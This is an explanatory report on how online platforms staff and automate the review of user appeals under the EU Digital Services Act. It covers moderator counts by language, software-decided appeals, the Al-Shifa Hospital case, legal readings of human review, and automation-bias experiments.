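Appeals against bans take longer to review. If an account has ten strikes, checking each for one minute takes ten minutes, and the reviewer must then consider whether a ban is a fair penalty. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 daily appeals concern bans and take 15 minutes each, while the rest take one minute. The average is then 2.4 minutes, and the platform needs 667 reviewers at work each day, who spend more than 60% of their time on bans.

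An average can also pressure reviewers to rush some cases. If a manager expects an average of one minute per case, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a ban has to make up the time, for example by deciding the next 18 cases in 30 seconds each.

The explanations and files that Meta has agreed to accept from EU users will also add to handling time. If reading this material takes an average of one extra minute per appeal, a platform with 100,000 appeals a day needs another 278 reviewers. Without the additional staff, reviewers have to skim the files or spend less time on the post.

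### When appeals exceed capacity

With 278 reviewers and one-minute reviews, the platform in the example can only just keep up with 100,000 appeals a day. If users start filing 120,000, the backlog grows by about 20,000 a day and reaches 600,000 after 30 days. If all appeals share one queue, a new appeal then waits about six days. Even if filings fall back to 100,000 a day, the wait stays at six days, because the reviewers have no spare time to reduce the backlog.

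The platform could stop the backlog from growing by having 56 more reviewers at work each day, which would mean employing about 78 more people. It would also have to train them. Meta, for example, gives reviewers of allegedly illegal content several weeks of training.

Instead of hiring more reviewers, the platform could cut the average review from 60 seconds to 50, stop accepting a sixth of appeals, or let software decide that sixth. Any of these would be cheaper and would stop the backlog from growing.

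Shorter reviews are probably harder for outsiders to detect than restrictions on appeals or the use of software to decide them. Users know when they can't appeal, but when an appeal fails, they can't tell whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds. The EU's Digital Services Act limits the use of software to decide appeals but sets no minimum time for a review, and faster reviews shorten the waiting times that platforms publish.

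A large company can also move staff between countries. Meta says its global teams let it redeploy reviewers quickly when demand surges in one country. This helps most with widely spoken languages and images that need no translation, and much less with a surge of appeals in a less widely spoken language such as Estonian.

### Moderators by platform and language

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. The table shows figures for the second half of 2025, compiled by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. These figures are one reporting round behind, because X and other platforms published newer reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission.

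| Moderators | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,704 | 3,674 | 1,059 | Not given |
| English | 308 | 1,321 | 1,088 | 3,543 |
| Spanish | 2,961 | 336 | 36 | 533 |
| French | 704 | 421 | 55 | 266 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 43 | 316 |
| Italian | 433 | 234 | 1 | 255 |
| Polish | 126 | 50 | 0 | 291 |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 0 | 24 |
| Estonian | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
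| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU languages covered, out of 24 | 23 | 22 | 9 | 23 |

These numbers are hard to compare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the same round of reports and found several defects:

- Facebook and Instagram share one group of moderators, so adding the two services together would count everyone twice. Meta also uses some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU. Those two languages account for more than 60% of its total.
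- Meta lists only 308 English-language moderators but describes all its moderators as proficient in English. The 308 appear to be the 4% who work only in English.
- YouTube reports 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language and does not explain what they do. It gives no overall total for its language moderators.
- X reports 1,088 English speakers out of a total of 1,059 moderators, which is impossible.

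Platforms may also count a moderator once for each language they speak. Few platforms state whether their moderators work full time, as the Danish study points out, so a moderator could work only a few hours a month. Headcount is therefore a poor substitute for the productive hours that the formula requires.

The reports also don't show how many people work on appeals. The figures for all eight platforms in the Danish study divide moderators by language, not by task. Meta says its moderation staff handle both appeals and reports of illegal content, but doesn't say how they divide their time. A platform could therefore move half its appeal reviewers to other work without changing its published numbers.

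### Small languages

A platform can have enough reviewers overall but too few for a particular language. X reports one moderator who speaks Italian. At five minutes per appeal and six productive hours a day, that person could decide 72 appeals a day if they did nothing else, and no other Italian-speaking moderator could cover their holidays. X reports no moderators for 15 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Polish and Dutch.

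The number of moderators a platform has for each language depends partly on its priorities. Snapchat has fewer Danish users than Facebook but reports 56 Danish-speaking moderators, while Facebook and Instagram share 25.

More reviewers in a language do not necessarily mean that a platform corrects more mistakes in it. Meta publishes, by language, the share of automated decisions on Facebook that it later overturned. In the first half of 2025, the share was 23.1% for Italian, which had 343 reviewers, 6.4% for Estonian, which had three, and 24.7% for Maltese, which had one. A low share could mean that the software makes few mistakes in a language or that few people are available to notice them.

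### How much time the staff could give each appeal

The platforms don't report handling time, but solving the formula for it gives a rough upper limit. If every moderator worked five days a week with six productive hours a day, took no holidays and reviewed only appeals, the figures for the second half of 2025 would allow about 11 minutes per appeal at TikTok, 24 at Meta and 79 at X.

The true averages are presumably much lower, because moderators also review posts that users have reported or software has flagged. If TikTok's moderators spent a tenth of their time on appeals, they would have just over a minute for each one. Spending five minutes on every appeal would take more than 40% of their working time.

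TikTok could also use software to settle many of the appeals, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest. The published numbers fit either brief reviews of every appeal or careful reviews of a few, and users cannot tell which kind of review their own appeal received.

X seems to have the most time per appeal, yet it reported no decision on about 74,000 of the 105,000 appeals it received in an average month, or 71%. Trujillo and colleagues say this category can include appeals that users withdrew, so the figure doesn't prove that X has a backlog. But if many users were still waiting for a decision, the cause was probably how X used its moderators or how few hours they worked, because X appears to have had enough of them.

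### Waiting times

Platforms do publish some waiting times, although most of the available figures concern first reviews of reported content.

| Median time | Stage | Period | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, appeals by owners of content or accounts | Appeal | First half of 2025 | 0.9 |
| Facebook and Instagram, appeals by people who reported content | Appeal | First half of 2025 | 0.9 |
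| Facebook, reports of illegal content | First review | First half of 2025 | 9.2 |
| Facebook, reports from officially approved organisations | First review | First half of 2025 | 8.4 |
| TikTok, reports of illegal hate speech | First review | Second half of 2025 | 3.05 |

The TikTok figure comes from Social Media Today and the others from Meta.

A user's wait is the time the appeal spends in a queue plus the handling time, and the queue can easily account for nearly all of it. A reviewer may take 20 seconds to decide an appeal that has waited six days. With no queue, a reviewer may spend half an hour on a case and still finish within an hour of the appeal. Meta's median of 0.9 hours shows only that, in half of the appeals, nobody spent more than 54 minutes reviewing the case before the decision. Those reviews could have taken 30 minutes or 30 seconds, or there may have been no human review.

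According to Meta's own figures, it decides a typical appeal about ten times faster than it acts on a typical report of illegal content. Meta says that people review all reports of illegal content except duplicates, which get the same decision as the original. It does not say whether people also review all appeals.

Software that settles many appeals within minutes could explain the gap, but so could other differences. When a reported post breaks none of Meta's rules, a reviewer also has to consider whether it breaks the law, which takes longer. Meta may also put appeals ahead of reports in the queue. The figures don't show how many appeals a person reviews, but they are a reason to ask Meta.

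### TikTok's staff cuts

TikTok has cut its moderation staff for the EU by about 40% since 2024.

| Period | TikTok moderators for the EU |
|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| December 2024 | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

The mix of staff was changing before the total fell. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok reduced its number of English-, French- and German-language moderators in the first half of 2024 but added moderators not tied to a language. These moderators can judge a video of a fight, but are little help when an appeal depends on what someone said.

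When TikTok's moderator total fell to 5,807, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* suggested that it might be relying more on AI. A much larger fall followed in 2025, when TikTok began replacing moderators in Berlin and the UK despite objections from trade unions. The EU figures count moderators by language, not by office, so they don't show how much of the fall came from either place.

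Some of the fall may also reflect a change in counting. Platforms must now apply a minimum standard of language ability, roughly upper intermediate, when they list moderators for a language. This could have removed some people who still work for TikTok from the lists. But the change seems unlikely to explain the loss of more than 2,000 moderators in a year, especially as TikTok's total still includes several hundred people not assigned to any EU language.

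The number of moderators for less widely spoken languages also fell. TikTok had 27 Danish-speaking moderators in 2023 and 11 in the second half of 2025. According to the Danish study, this is especially worrying because children and teenagers account for an estimated 43% of the time people in Denmark spend on the platform.

TikTok had slightly more moderators in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, an increase of 64. Its number of users grew faster, to 189 million, so it had slightly fewer moderators per user. In the same period, it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review, according to Social Media Today.

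Because software makes most of TikTok's removals, appeals could become a larger part of the remaining moderators' work. People were involved in about 6 million removals in the first half of 2026, or roughly 34,000 a day. If appeals continued at the previous half-year's rate of 82,000 a day and a person decided each one, moderators would handle more than twice as many appeals as removals. They also review posts they leave up, so this comparison understates their work outside appeals. The staff TikTok needs for appeals depends on how many users appeal and how long each review takes, and automating the original removals does not reduce the number of appeals or the time per review.

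## Appeals decided by software

A platform can save its reviewers' time by letting software alone decide appeals as well as removals. Whether the user gets a real second chance then depends largely on whether the software has information that the first decision lacked.

| How software decides | What is new in the second decision | Mistakes it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the appeal because the first score was high | Nothing | None |
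| Runs the same classifier again | Nothing, unless the platform has changed the model or threshold | Only those that the change fixes |
| Restores the post because the score is low | A higher bar for keeping the post down | Some uncertain removals |
| Runs a different or newer model | Another assessment of the same post | Those that the two models do not share |
| Gives a large language model (LLM) the policy and the user's statement | The user's explanation and any files | Some that came from missing context |

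Rejecting appeals based on the original score is the cheapest method and the least useful to the user. If the history teacher explained the purpose of the lesson, the score would not change. Running the same classifier on the video again normally produces the same score, even though it looks more like a review.

Automatic restoration helps some users but also brings back posts that break a platform's rules. In the earlier example of a platform choosing a threshold, suppose it removes posts that score above 70 but restores any appealed post that scores below 90. If everyone appealed, it would restore 800 innocent posts and 2,800 that broke the rule. In practice, violators would probably appeal less often than other users, so innocent posts would make up a larger share of those restored. But the 300 innocent posts that scored above 90 would stay down, including a lesson that the classifier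 confidently mislabelled.

A newer model might do better, for instance by analysing the teacher's narration as well as the footage. But old and new models are often trained on decisions by the same people. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), reviewers label each violation with the policy it broke, and the company uses their decisions to train and refine its technology. If those reviewers have been too quick to remove archive footage, both models will probably make the same mistake.

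Only an LLM that receives the user's statement can consider the facts in it. For the lesson, it could check a transcript for the commentary the teacher describes. A hacked account is harder to judge because a scammer can also claim to have been hacked, so the model would need login records or other evidence. Users could also write statements designed to manipulate the model.

### Shared errors

Suppose users file 100,000 appeals, of which 30,000 concern wrongful removals. Nobody knows the true share, but 30% matches the EU reversal rate that the European Commission reported. The table compares three ways of deciding the appeals.

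| Second decision | Innocent posts restored | Innocent posts still down | Violating posts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, unchanged | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Different model that repeats 70% of the first model's errors | 9,000 | 21,000 | Depends on its new errors |
| Reviewer with an independent 10% error rate | 27,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewer is far better for innocent users but puts 7,000 violating posts back online, because the reviewer also gets 10% of the 70,000 justified removals wrong. About a fifth of the posts the reviewer restores should have stayed down. A platform might accept that for spam, but for child abuse material it would probably want a second person to confirm each restoration.

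A model's overall accuracy does not show how many of its predecessor's errors it repeats. Suppose the old model removed a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and a new model classifies the same posts with only 40,000 errors. The new model is more accurate, but if 35,000 of its errors are ones that the old model also made, it would uphold 70% of the wrongful removals on appeal. To learn how the new model would handle appeals, a company therefore has to test it on posts that the old model wrongly removed, since tests on ordinary posts would show little about this.

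Human reviewers are not fully independent either. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that a second review shares the platform's policy, training and tools with the first. If the software, the second review and the platform's own audits all misread a policy in the same way, fewer appeals succeed and the audits report higher precision. The published figures then look better than they should, and readers cannot detect the error from them. The example assumes that the reviewer errs independently 10% of the time, so it overstates how well the reviewer catches the software's mistakes.

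Software does less harm if it can restore posts but not reject appeals. In the example, the different model would restore its 9,000 wrongly removed posts and pass the remaining appeals to people. If it restored no violating posts, reviewers would get 91,000 appeals, including 21,000 for wrongly removed posts. At the same error rate, they would restore 18,900 of those posts, bringing the total to 27,900. This is slightly more than reviewers would restore alone, and they would have 9% fewer cases to review.

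### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video apparently filmed just after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and the caption blamed the Israeli army. Meta's software removed the video under the company's rules on graphic violence. When the user appealed, software rejected the appeal because Meta's classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*. The Oversight Board said when it announced its ruling that both decisions were based on a classifier score "without any human review".

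The user then appealed to the Board. After the Board identified the case for review, Meta looked at the video again. The rule it had applied banned videos of people with visible internal organs outside a medical setting, and Meta could not conclusively tell whether this video showed any. Meta decided that even if organs were visible, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. It restored the video with a warning before the end of November.

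The classifier's confidence was high for a video that Meta later called borderline. Running it again would probably have changed nothing, and even a perfect detector of internal organs would not have detected the user's purpose, which was clear from the caption. The Oversight Board found that Meta's systems did not appear to be set up to put a warning screen on graphic posts that condemned violence or raised awareness of it. It was also unclear whether the classifiers could send such posts to a person. The software's only options were apparently to leave the video up unchanged or remove it, when the correct decision was to leave it up with a warning screen.

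Meta lowered its removal thresholds for graphic content from Israel and Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October and had not raised them again by 11 December. Appeals matter more when thresholds are low, because posts removed at lower scores are more likely to have broken no rules. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the error in this case, although the classifier's high confidence suggests that the video could have been removed under the old threshold too.

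Meta also withheld strikes during the conflict when it automatically removed posts that matched videos its specialist teams had already judged to be violations. This protected accounts from bans but did not restore the posts.

The Board chose the case as typical of the appeals it was receiving from the region, but software may not have rejected the others. One case is also not enough to tell how often Meta decided appeals this way.

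### LLMs as second reviewers

An LLM given the caption and the full policy could in principle have recognised that the user was raising awareness. Little published research addresses whether LLMs do this reliably, and most of the available evidence concerns other parts of moderation.

TikTok was testing LLMs in moderation in 2025 to improve accuracy and speed, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*. Meta compares its new AI systems with its most experienced reviewers before deploying them, and reports that in an early test on sexual solicitation the AI made fewer mistakes than people. But the published results cover finding violations, not reconsidering removals, and do not show how many of the old systems' errors the new ones repeat.

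Academic researchers have tested software on a narrower task, using the statements of reasons that the DSA requires platforms to give users. The European Commission collects these statements in a public database. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Eßer and Spanakis (2025) compared how well several retrieval and language models could match each decision in a set of TikTok's statements to the relevant clause of the platform's policy. Aspromonte and colleagues (2024) had used several LLMs working together for a similar task.

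An LLM that decides appeals would have to find the right rule before it could judge whether a post broke it. But the statements in the database describe decisions without including the posts, so a model could match every statement to the correct clause and still be unable to recognise when a post is teaching history.

A better experiment would start with real appeals that experts had judged without knowing the platform's decision. The LLM would receive the post, the policy and the user's statement, and researchers would count how many permitted posts and how many violating posts it restored. They could run each case again without the user's statement to measure how much it helped. They should also include false statements, since a model that treated every statement as true would restore all the permitted posts and most of the violating ones.

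### What platforms disclose

The DSA does not allow platforms to decide appeals by software alone, but the reports it requires make it hard to tell how much of the work on appeals software does. The EU's standard template puts appeals in one table and automated moderation in another, according to Maynard, who compiles the platforms' figures on a personal website. The template also asks for accuracy figures on "automatically removed content", as Agarwal and colleagues note, and that wording seems to leave out software that upholds removals on appeal.

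In March 2026, Meta said that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it made no such promise for appeals against removed posts. Its report on Instagram for the first half of 2025 gives the number of appeals and the number that succeeded, but not the number that software decided.

Keeping Meta's promise on bans takes a lot of work. In the first half of 2025, Instagram received 11.9 million appeals against account terminations in the EU and Facebook received 3.8 million, or about 87,000 a day in total. Drecksler (2026) reported in August that Meta has since cut its moderators for the EU to roughly 5,900 as it shifts work to AI. If each moderator worked six productive hours a day, these appeals alone would occupy more than a quarter of them at five minutes per appeal and about 86% at 15 minutes. Meta's global pool of reviewers for content that requires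 no language skills, about 4,600 people in 2025, would ease the load. With this many appeals, Meta still has a strong reason to let software prepare the decisions that people make.

Before the DSA applied, Google wrote in *Complying with the Digital Services Act* that "the YouTube team reviews all creator appeals". This is plausible. YouTube handled about 7 million appeals in the EU in the second half of 2025, or 38,000 a day, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. At five minutes each, they would take about 530 reviewers on duty each day, and YouTube reports several thousand moderators. However, YouTube does use software alone for some related work, such as processing legal notices. It handled 221,631 of about 742,000 notices this way in the first half of 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

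TikTok reversed 46.2% of the appeals it decided in the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count, so it cannot simply have been repeating its first decisions. Human reviewers, a newer model or a stricter threshold could each have produced those reversals.

TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in that period were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. That figure depends on what counts as confirmation. If a platform counts every decision that no appeal overturned as correct, it can raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

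In a report covering April to September 2024, X said that reviewers assess appeals and pass difficult ones to specialists. In most languages, it reported reversing between 7% and 12% of appealed automated suspensions for spam and platform manipulation, but 1% or fewer of appealed manual suspensions. The second review evidently caught some of the software's errors.

The overturn rate for X's automated suspensions over child sexual exploitation was below 1% in nearly every language, although users appealed many of them. The original decisions may have been very accurate, since X uses digital fingerprints to detect known abuse material. But the rate would be just as low if the second review repeated the errors of the first.

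Even the data on first decisions are contradictory. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but described the corresponding actions in the EU database as not fully automated. Independent auditors have access to more than the public does, and a review by the accounting firm KPMG found that the handling of appeals was among the duties on which they gave platforms the most negative opinions. Auditors can object to an appeal system for reasons other than automation, so these opinions don't show that software was the problem.

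### Speed, consistency and reviewers' welfare

The most obvious argument for automated appeals is speed. A user whose post is restored within minutes loses much less than one who waits six days. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of moderation under the DSA, found that automation was associated with faster enforcement and manual moderation with longer delays. This correlation may not be causal, since platforms probably automate the easier cases. The study also covers moderation in general, not appeals specifically.

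Speed is mainly valuable when the appeal succeeds. A fast rejection lets the user appeal to an outside body sooner, as the user in the Al-Shifa case did, but few users do this. Software that only restores posts also may not save enough work to prevent a backlog. The platform in the earlier staffing example had to close a sixth of its appeals without review to keep up, but the model that repeats 70% of errors would settle only 9% of appeals by restoring the post. Such a platform would be tempted to let software reject appeals too.

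The available figures suggest that consistency is a weaker argument for automation in practice than in theory. *Trading nuance for scale* also found that automated moderation was more uniform across countries. A classifier doesn't get tired or change how it interprets a rule from day to day, but it can still make more mistakes in some languages than in others. According to Meta, Instagram later restored 6.1% of the Spanish-language content that its software had acted on in the first half of 2025, but 22.1% of the Danish. The Italian figure was 6.6% on Instagram and 23.1% on Facebook, although the two services share their Italian-speaking reviewers. Differences in what people post and how often they appeal could account for some of these gaps.

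The case for automating appeals is stronger in languages with few or no reviewers. Meta says its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its previous systems covered about 80 languages. A user who posts in Estonian may be better off with a good model than with a reviewer who relies on a translation tool, or than waiting a long time for one of the few reviewers who can read the post. But a model may be inaccurate in a language it covers, so a platform should test it in each language before using it for appeals.

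Automation can also spare reviewers from seeing disturbing material. This matters because the work can be distressing enough that both Meta and X provide psychological support. But automatic restoration does little to protect reviewers, because the posts it takes out of the queue are mostly ones the software rates as harmless. To spare them the worst images, a platform has to let software reject the appeals with the highest scores, such as the one over the Al-Shifa video.

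A platform could keep human review and reduce reviewers' exposure to the images by blurring them and showing the caption and the user's statement first. In the Al-Shifa case, a reviewer could have told from the caption alone that the user was condemning the violence.

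## What counts as human reconsideration

The DSA lets software make the original decision alone, but Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide appeals under the "supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by software alone. The wording matters because companies may do no more than the law requires. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that automated systems decide essentially every eligible case unless the law requires human review.

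### A person in every case, or supervision of the system

On a strict reading of Article 20(6), a person must take part in deciding every appeal. The provision applies to "decisions", and if software rejects an appeal that nobody has looked at, that decision seems to rest solely on automated means. Husovec also focuses on the individual decision. On his reading, humans must oversee the reasoned decision that the user receives, which must at least respond properly to the user's objections. A standard message that ignored the history teacher's explanation would presumably not meet that minimum.

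On a looser reading, staff may supervise a largely automated process. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that "supervision" leaves room for a higher-level role than examining each complaint. They also cite Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, whose wording makes complaint systems, rather than individual complaints, "subject to human review where automated means are used".

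Their practical argument is that reviewers are already overworked and tend to defer to software, so requiring them to look at every appeal would mostly produce more rubber-stamping. They would prefer a smaller, better-trained and better-paid staff who study representative samples of decisions and correct the software. But they think someone banned from a platform entirely should generally be able to appeal to a person and communicate with them, except perhaps in cases such as spam and duplicate accounts.

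Checking a sample of decisions can reveal repeated errors, but it rarely helps a particular user. Suppose software decides 100,000 appeals a day and experts check 1,000 of them. If the software wrongly rejects the teacher's appeal, there is a 1% chance that an expert will see it. The experts may notice that the software keeps rejecting lessons with archive footage. The platform can then fix the problem for future users, but the teacher benefits only if it also reopens old cases.

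The DSA's duty to reverse a decision applies when "a complaint" contains sufficient grounds, which suggests that the platform owes this duty to each user. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot remove a requirement from it, so the strict reading seems closer to the text. But Griffin and Stallman are right that a person's presence guarantees little, so what that person does matters even under the strict reading.

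### What auditors have accepted

Very large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the DSA. In the report X (2025) published, the accounting firm BDO gave the company a positive opinion on Article 20(6). BDO inspected records from X's complaint system and found that a qualified staff member had made each decision. This is close to the strict reading, since BDO checked that a person made each decision, not just that someone was in charge of the system.

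However, BDO's published findings do not include what the staff saw, how long they spent or how often they disagreed with the software. X redacted the details of what BDO inspected, so readers cannot tell how many decisions BDO covered. The entry on Article 20(6) does not define "supervision" or "appropriately qualified", although the report defines "undue delay" in confirming receipt of a notice as more than seven days.

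X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had also given it a positive opinion on Article 20(6), in the report that X (2024) published. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI's report was relatively critical and included negative opinions on X's management of wider risks.

Other platforms also did well on human involvement, which Article 20(6) requires. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that about 90% of the opinions on that article were positive, compared with 57% on the duty to inform users of the outcome without undue delay. The rate may be high because platforms do provide human involvement, or because it is easy to demonstrate. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that the first round of audits disclosed compliance benchmarks that the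 platforms had defined themselves. If a platform defines human involvement as a click by a trained employee, an auditor who applies that benchmark will count every such click as human involvement.

### Tests from data protection law

Data protection lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them similarly significantly. Losing an account seems more likely to qualify than having one comment hidden. The EU's data protection authorities, acting together as the EDPB (2025), have issued guidelines on how the GDPR and the DSA interact, including in internal appeals.

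Earlier guidance from the same authorities interpreted "solely" to mean that no human was involved in the decision. The guidance seems intended not to count people who have no real authority to overturn the result, since a literal reading would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposed.

The EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score, even if the bank makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used software to score how likely people were to repay loans, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend.

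The guidance addresses what the reviewer is able to do, while the SCHUFA judgment addresses how much the software's output shapes the result. Both matter for appeals, because a reviewer may have full authority to restore a post and still follow the classifier's score every time. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, such an appeal could count as automated even though a person completed it.

This is only an analogy, because the Court was interpreting the GDPR and not the DSA. Article 22 also has exceptions, including one for automated decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The DSA's appeal system is arguably one of those safeguards, so Article 22 does not clearly entitle every user to a human decision on an appeal. A Dutch court considered how these laws apply to automated restrictions in a case against X, discussed later with X's appeals.

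### How people respond to a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of moderation in conflicts between unequal parties, cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and their judgments came to closely match the software's. Experiments on related tasks provide more detailed evidence.

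In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested 450 members of the public in Germany, not professional moderators. Each participant went through a simulated feed of 12 posts and had to identify which law each of the two illegal posts broke. Some participants saw one AI suggestion with a short justification. Others saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. For each of these participants, the researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

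| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 46% | 86.7% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 74% | 82.0% | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong and gave a single suggestion, more than half of participants chose the wrong law. Some of them may have made a different mistake from the AI's, so the share who followed it could be smaller. Seeing arguments on both sides helped considerably. It may also have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

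Participants were much better at spotting a suggestion that had nothing to do with the post than one that was nearly right. This is discouraging for appeals like the teacher's, where the suggestion that the video contains extremist material is true but incomplete.

Choosing the right law more often did not make participants more lenient. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could also be due to chance, but the experiment gives no reason to think that balanced arguments alone would prevent excessive penalties. Considering both sides also takes longer. If every review took 16% longer, as in the table, the platform in the earlier staffing example would need about 322 reviewers on duty instead of 278.

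The effort of disagreeing with an AI also affects how many of its errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

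Many appeal systems could easily have the same flaw. If reviewers can uphold a removal with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it, they have a reason to uphold it. A platform can avoid this by requiring an equally detailed explanation for either decision. It could also hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, although neither experiment tested this.

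Professional reviewers may be less easily misled by AI than people recruited online. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker where experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The review suggests that many online participants had little incentive to check the AI carefully because they wanted to finish as many tasks as possible. A moderator with a strict quota has a similarly weak incentive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, all of which a platform controls.

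Asking a second reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. Beck and colleagues point out that when several people see the same suggestion, their agreement can make the results look more reliable than they are. Two reviewers who both see "violent extremism" above the teacher's video may agree because the label influenced them both.

### Five criteria

Article 20(6) does not list what a reviewer must do, but the legal tests and experiments suggest five things that an auditor could check.

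| Criterion | What the platform's records should show |
|---|---|
| A different decision-maker | The reviewer took no part in the original decision |
| Full content and the user's reasons | The reviewer opened the relevant material, including the user's statement and files |
| Enough time | The reviewer spent long enough to examine that material |
| Power to reverse | The reviewer could restore the post or account as easily as uphold the decision |
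| A recorded reason | The reviewer explained the outcome and answered the user's main objection |

Having a different person review the appeal matters most when a person made the original decision, because people are reluctant to admit their own mistakes. When software made the decision, any human reviewer meets this criterion, so this is the easiest of the five to satisfy.

The material a reviewer needs depends on the appeal. For a ban, it may include every strike and the account's login history. The platform also has to keep this material, because a reviewer cannot reconsider a post that is no longer available. KPMG found that some auditors objected to platforms restricting the underlying content or account data too early.

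No fixed review time is enough for every case, but time is still a useful check because a reviewer who closes an appeal after ten seconds cannot have read a two-page statement. Beck and colleagues also cite research finding that time pressure makes people more likely to stick to an initial suggestion.

A recorded reason can show whether the reviewer considered what the user wrote. But a language model could draft a convincing reason for a decision that nobody thought about, so an auditor should compare the reason with the record of what the reviewer opened and for how long.

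The power to reverse a decision is hard to verify from a job description. Reviewers who almost never depart from the software's recommendations may lack the authority to do so or may be accepting them without checking, but the software could also be right nearly every time. A platform can test this by including, among the ordinary appeals, some that experts have already judged to be justified, each with a false recommendation to reject it. The share of these appeals that reviewers grant measures how independent they are in practice.

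### Two reviews of the same lesson

Suppose the teacher appeals and explains that the extremist footage is part of a lesson on propaganda.

The platform gives the case to a reviewer called Anna. Her screen shows the flagged minute of video, labelled "violent extremism, 97% confidence". She does not open the link to the teacher's statement. She can uphold the removal with one click, but restoring the video would require a written justification and a supervisor's approval. She watches for 20 seconds and clicks "uphold", and the system records "violation confirmed".

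Anna took no part in the original removal, but her review fails the other four criteria. It could still pass an audit that only checked whether a qualified employee made the decision. It would be less likely to pass under the reasoning in SCHUFA, because the classifier's score effectively determined the result.

Suppose the case goes to Ben instead. He sees the teacher's statement first, and the system hides the score. He reads the lesson transcript, watches the footage and the discussion on either side of it, and finds that the teacher explains how the speaker misled the crowd. After five minutes he restores the video without needing anyone's approval. He writes that the lesson analyses the footage and that the exception for educational material applies.

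Ben's review meets all five criteria but takes 15 times as long as Anna's. It would also have met them if he had upheld the removal for a reason he could explain, such as the video's description directing students to the group's recruitment page. The criteria cover how a platform reached its decision, so a review can meet all of them and still reach the wrong answer.

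## Appeals against channel terminations at YouTube

Outsiders cannot see what kind of human review an appeal to YouTube gets, or whether it gets one at all. In November 2025, creators who had lost their channels tried to work this out from how quickly YouTube rejected their appeals.

### The November 2025 dispute

On 3 November, Enderman, a creator of videos about Windows with more than 350,000 subscribers, posted a farewell video. YouTube had linked Enderman to a banned Japanese channel that the creator claimed to know nothing about. Other creators reported bans over the same link, and YouTube restored several of their channels within days.

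Appeals from creators banned for spam were mostly less successful. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, several creators posted screenshots of rejections that arrived two to five minutes after they appealed. Others were still waiting for a decision. On 8 November, YouTube's support account on X, TeamYouTube, told a creator whose appeal had been pending since 1 October that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response". Creators asked how appeals rejected within minutes could have been manually reviewed. The next day, a post that accused YouTube of "openly lying" about manual review drew 73,000 views.

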